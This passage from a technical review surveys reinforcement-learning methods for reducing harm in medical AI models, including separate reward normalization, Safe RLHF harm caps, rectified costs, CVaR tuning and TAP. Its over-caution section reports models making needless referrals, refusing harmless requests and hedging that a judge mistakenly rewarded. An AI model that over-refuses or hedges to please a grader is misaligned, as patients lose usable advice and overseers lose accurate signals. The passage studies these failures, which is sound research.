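- In *GDPO* (2026), a small model learned to call software tools with one reward for correctness and another for format. Its output had the correct format 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 0% of the time without the division.
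- *KlinikeBench* (2026) trained a model to act as a clinician without dividing, but didn't compare this with the usual method.

*GDPO* instead normalizes each reward separately and then adds them up. If severe faults have their own reward, a developer can apply the severity weight after normalization, so that it doesn't cancel out. Separate rewards also preserve information about what kind of fault an answer contains. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that when rewards are added first, answers with the same total get the same training signal, even if their strengths and weaknesses are quite different. For example, the no-ambulance and diclofenac answers would get the same signal because both have a reward of 0.60.

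Another option is to divide by the spread across the whole batch of prompts, as *MedGuardBench* (2026) does when training models to check whether a medicine is safe for a particular patient. All penalties in a batch are then divided by the same number, so their ratios stay the same.

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents that support caregivers, bypasses the comparison for safety violations. Every turn of a conversation with a violation gets a fixed negative advantage of $-\lambda$, however well the rest of the conversation went. The method uses one value of $\lambda$, but a developer could set a larger one for each higher grade of severity. The penalty would still teach the model to avoid a violation when all eight conversations contain it, because each would get $-\lambda$ rather than zero, but it wouldn't teach the model what to do instead.

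At least one medical training run has used penalties graded by severity. In their psychiatric interviews, Schmidgall and colleagues deducted 3.0 for contraindicated advice and 1.5 for under-triage, counting only the worst fault in each of two sets. Contraindicated advice fell by a larger proportion than under-triage, as expected if the weights worked. But the researchers didn't train a model with different penalties for comparison, and contraindicated advice may simply be easier to unlearn.

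### Capping average harm

Instead of folding harm into the reward, a developer can limit it directly. Safe RLHF did this by maximizing helpfulness *r* while keeping the average cost *c* below a threshold *d*. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the formulas:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c]\le d,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[r-\lambda(c-d)\right]$$

Training maximizes the second expression while adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$. While average cost is above the threshold, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. The developer chooses how much harm to accept, and the algorithm finds the penalty that holds harm to that level.

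The weakness is that safe answers can pay for unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues give an example with two answers, one very safe with a cost of -10 and one unsafe with a cost of 5. The average is -2.5, so the model passes a cap of zero although half its answers are unsafe. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization, counts every negative cost as zero:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[r-\lambda\max(c,0)\right]$$

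An especially safe answer then cannot offset an unsafe one. On Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF brought the average cost down to -6.9, well under the cap, but the cost model still rated 23% of answers unsafe. The rectified version reduced this to 9%, and helpfulness rose slightly. GPT-4 also rated the rectified version safer, but it was much stricter, judging only 69% of its answers safe, compared with 46% for Safe RLHF.

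Rectification stops the offsetting but doesn't restore severity. The cost model was trained on comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels, so a cost of 5 doesn't mean five times the harm of a cost of 1. A medical version would need costs based on severity grades.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes a constraint that could use the grades without turning them into numbers. The trained model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost. Applied to severity grades, this would mean that the trained model could make no more severe errors than the reference model, no more errors that are moderate or worse, and no more errors overall. Nobody would have to decide whether severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm. However, the rule would reject a model that made half as many severe errors but slightly more errors in total.

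In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested capped training on medical decisions. They built simulated consultations from 2,428 records of visits to general practitioners, and trained Qwen2.5-7B to question the patient, order tests, and then either treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. The test set had 201 patients who needed a referral and 284 who didn't.

| Training | Correct diagnosis | Missed referrals | Needless referrals |
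|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with harm cap | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

The cap did better on every measure, but the difference in missed referrals was three patients, which could easily be chance. Both trained models still missed more than four in five of the patients who needed a specialist, probably in part because the untrained model referred so few of them. If it had referred each such patient 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight responses would have contained no referral to learn from. The researchers also limited the multiplier on safety to 6 to keep training stable, so the algorithm couldn't keep raising the penalty until the model met the cap.

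A cap on harm is only as reliable as the harm values it uses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) trained on simplified cases with hand-set harm values, and acknowledges that clinical experts haven't validated them.

### Training on the worst answers

Another approach is to improve only the worst answers. Risk-averse fine-tuning, introduced in 2024, maximizes CVaR for each prompt *x*:

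$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r)\right]$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, only the worst tenth of answers counts, so excellent answers can't make up for dangerous ones.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares different fractions on a very small model. On a task about avoiding harmful replies, where higher scores are safer, the worst fifth of answers averaged 8.48 for the model trained on its worst 10% and 5.57 for the model trained on its worst 90%. The researchers also trained a single model whose fraction can be set at the time of use. It did nearly as well as separately trained models, and far better than an untrained model told in words how careful to be. In principle, a hospital and a consumer app could use the same model with different levels of caution.

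Small groups also limit this method. The worst 10% of eight answers is less than one answer, and an error that happens once in 1,000 tries will rarely appear in a group of eight.

TAP, the method that did best in Dong and colleagues' tests, keeps GRPO's groups but gives the worst answers more influence. It converts each reward to a standardized score $z_i$, as GRPO does, and then computes

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2z_j}},\qquad A_i=1-G\,w_i$$

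TAP's weight $w_i$ grows exponentially as an answer falls further behind the rest of its group. When one answer in eight is faulty, it gets an advantage of -6.87 and the others get +0.98, compared with -2.65 and +0.38 under GRPO. When half the answers are faulty, the advantages stay close to ±1, as in GRPO. TAP therefore gives rare failures more influence than common ones.

TAP standardizes the rewards first, so when only one answer in a group fails, it gets -6.87 whether it left out a diet tip or the advice to call an ambulance. Dong and colleagues also tried the exponential weights on the raw rewards, which would have preserved differences in severity. Harm was higher on all three models and reached 99.6% on Gemma. They explain that the rewards in a group become more alike as training proceeds, so the extra weight on the worst answer fades. TAP therefore gives more weight to rare failures,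 and a developer who also wants more weight on severe ones has to add that separately.

The harm cap did better on a second set of tasks than on those in the table above. Gemma's harm rate was 98.6% with GRPO, 67.6% with the harm cap, and 25.4% with TAP.

### Over-caution

Heavier penalties for missed emergencies can make a model refer too many people. In Chen and colleagues' test, ordinary GRPO led to 12 fewer missed referrals and 21 more needless ones, or 1.75 needless referrals for each miss avoided. With the harm cap, there was about one needless referral for each miss avoided. Both trade-offs are worthwhile if a missed referral is at least twice as bad as a needless one.

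Models that were not trained on these cases show how large the tradeoff between missed and needless referrals can be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 77.1% of the necessary referrals but referred only 13.4% of the patients who could have stayed with their general practitioner. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, missed 40.3% of the necessary referrals but referred 71.8% of those patients. A penalty based only on missed referrals would favor Kimi.

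*MedGuardBench* hints at the same trade-off in medication checks. Reinforcement learning with a hand-set reward that prioritized detecting risks caught the largest share of unsafe cases. A different training method gave the most accurate verdicts overall, probably because reinforcement learning raised more false alarms.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* studies ordinary fine-tuning on a mix of safety examples and general medical ones. It finds that the weight on the safety examples controls a trade-off between medical ability and patient safety, and it cites earlier findings that too much safety training can make models refuse harmless requests.

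Training on the worst answers can also make other answers worse. Liu and colleagues trained their small model to write positive film reviews. Compared with training on the worst 90%, training on the worst 10% raised the average score in the worst fifth from 0.29 to 0.66, but lowered the average over the worst four-fifths from 0.89 to 0.79. There was no such loss on the task about harmful replies, so whether it occurs depends on the task.

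Training can avoid over-caution if the reward treats it as a failure. In Dong and colleagues' tasks, an agent that refused or didn't finish earned a low reward, so refusals ranked among the worst answers, along with harmful ones. TAP's agents still completed 94% to 99% of the tasks without a hazard. They had learned to check before acting. For a chatbot, that might mean asking about shortness of breath before recommending anything.

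Hedging is harder to prevent, because judges sometimes reward it. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asked how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varied by region. The answer said that guidelines differ between regions but gave no schedule. The judge credited the answer with asking where the patient lived, which it hadn't done.

False alarms from the judge can have a similar effect. When dangerous recommendations are rare, even a judge that seldom makes mistakes can penalize more safe answers than dangerous ones. Normalizing the rewards can then make each mistaken penalty as strong as a correct one. If most of the flagged answers name a painkiller, the model may learn to stop naming painkillers, even for patients who need one.
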